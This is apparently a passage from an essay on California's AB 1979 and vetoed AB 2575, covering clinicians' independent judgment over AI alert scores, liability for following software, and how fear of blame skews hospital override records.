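In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one California bill on clinical judgment, AB 1979, and vetoed another, AB 2575. AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Reed Smith, requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff retain independent professional judgment when an AI system informs care. The law's definition of these systems includes those that help decide the timing of care, so it clearly covers a learned deterioration score. It probably does not cover a fixed rule such as NEWS2, because California's health code defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output.

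The law also bars AI from independently performing functions that only licensed staff may perform, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). A score that adds an alert should cause no legal difficulty, since a nurse or doctor still decides what to do. A score that silently cancels a call is harder to defend. If deciding that a patient with a NEWS2 of 7 needs no urgent review is a clinical judgment, the software has made it without a clinician. A hospital could reply that its clinicians made the judgment when they approved the policy. No court has had a chance to settle this yet. A good record of overrides would help a hospital show that its staff do exercise judgment.

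AB 2575, as amended in April 2026, would have gone further by prohibiting employers from retaliating against staff for overriding technology or for complying with it. It would also have required hospitals to notify staff at least 90 days before a material change in a tool's role in decisions, presumably including a change from adding alerts to cancelling them.

The bill's author, Assembly member Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers then risk blame when they follow bad advice. The California Nurses Association and the Labor Federation sponsored the bill. Opponents included the California Medical Association, the California Hospital Association and the Chamber of Commerce. Opponents argued in letters that AI works best as an aid to licensed professionals. Supporters would probably agree, so the dispute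 was about how to enforce that principle.

Newsom objected in his veto message that the ban on retaliation would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. The concern is reasonable. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for dismissing ten alerts and the nurse complains of retaliation, someone has to decide whether the dismissals were good practice, and even expert reviewers have to read patients' records to do that. But this is a reason to give the decision to a different body, such as a panel of clinicians, and it doesn't justify leaving the nurse without protection.

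AB 2575 would also have stopped companies and hospitals from arguing in lawsuits that a health worker's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the connection between a defendant's conduct and the harm. In American law, a defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that such an event occurred. The veto message does not mention this provision, according to Nonalgorithmic, so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

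California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. After the veto, a hospital or vendor cannot put all the blame on the software, but it can still try to blame the nurse who followed it. Courts are generally reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that following a wrong score is very foreseeable. Blaming the nurse may therefore often fail in court, but a nurse can't count on that when deciding whether to dismiss an alert.

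The provision also had a drawback. If a vendor had clearly warned hospitals about a fault, and a clinician had ignored both the warning and an obviously ill patient, the vendor could not have used this defence. It could presumably still have argued that the clinician shared the blame.

### How fear of blame changes the record

These legal risks can affect what staff enter in the log. A nurse who dismisses an alert because nobody is free to respond might choose "already under treatment" from the menu, since the true reason looks like neglect. Suppose 30 of 100 overrides happen because of short staffing, and staff give a legally safer reason for 20 of them. The hospital would see only 10 overrides due to short staffing. It might conclude that many alerts repeat what staff already know and let a score suppress them, when the ward needed another nurse. A model trained on those reasons would learn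 the same mistake.

Fear of blame can also lead staff to accept alerts they would otherwise dismiss. If dismissing an alert requires a name and a reason while accepting it requires neither, accepting is safer for the clinician. In the earlier worked example, the fixed rule produces about 450 false alerts a month at a 300-bed hospital. If nurses who normally dismiss half of these started passing them all on, the rapid response team would get about seven extra calls a day. The override rate would fall, and a manager might conclude that staff trusted the alerts more.

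Hospitals can reduce both problems by collecting less data and keeping its different uses separate. The list of reasons should include honest but awkward answers, such as "no one available", and staff should also give reasons for a sample of the alerts they accept. Analysts can work with codes in place of names, while the patient's own record still shows who made the decision. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can keep some safety analyses out of court, but it does not protect the original patient record. Hospitals should explain this to staff instead of promising that nobody will read their reasons.

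The time of each entry also matters. A reason entered at 21:00 for a decision made at 14:12, after the patient has gone to intensive care, may be a defence rather than a record of what the doctor thought at the time. The system should keep the original entry and add later corrections with their own times. An activity log can help check entries, but it can't always establish whether they are true. If the registrar claims to have examined patient A at 13:50 and first opened the record at 14:11, the claim may still be true, because a doctor can examine a patient without touching a computer.

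The record of patient B's hidden alert doesn't list a clinician who decided against a call, because the software hid the alert under a policy. After a death, an investigator might turn to the nurse who took the vital signs at 14:00, since that is the only name near the alert. The record should therefore also show who approved the higher limit, when, and based on which test results.
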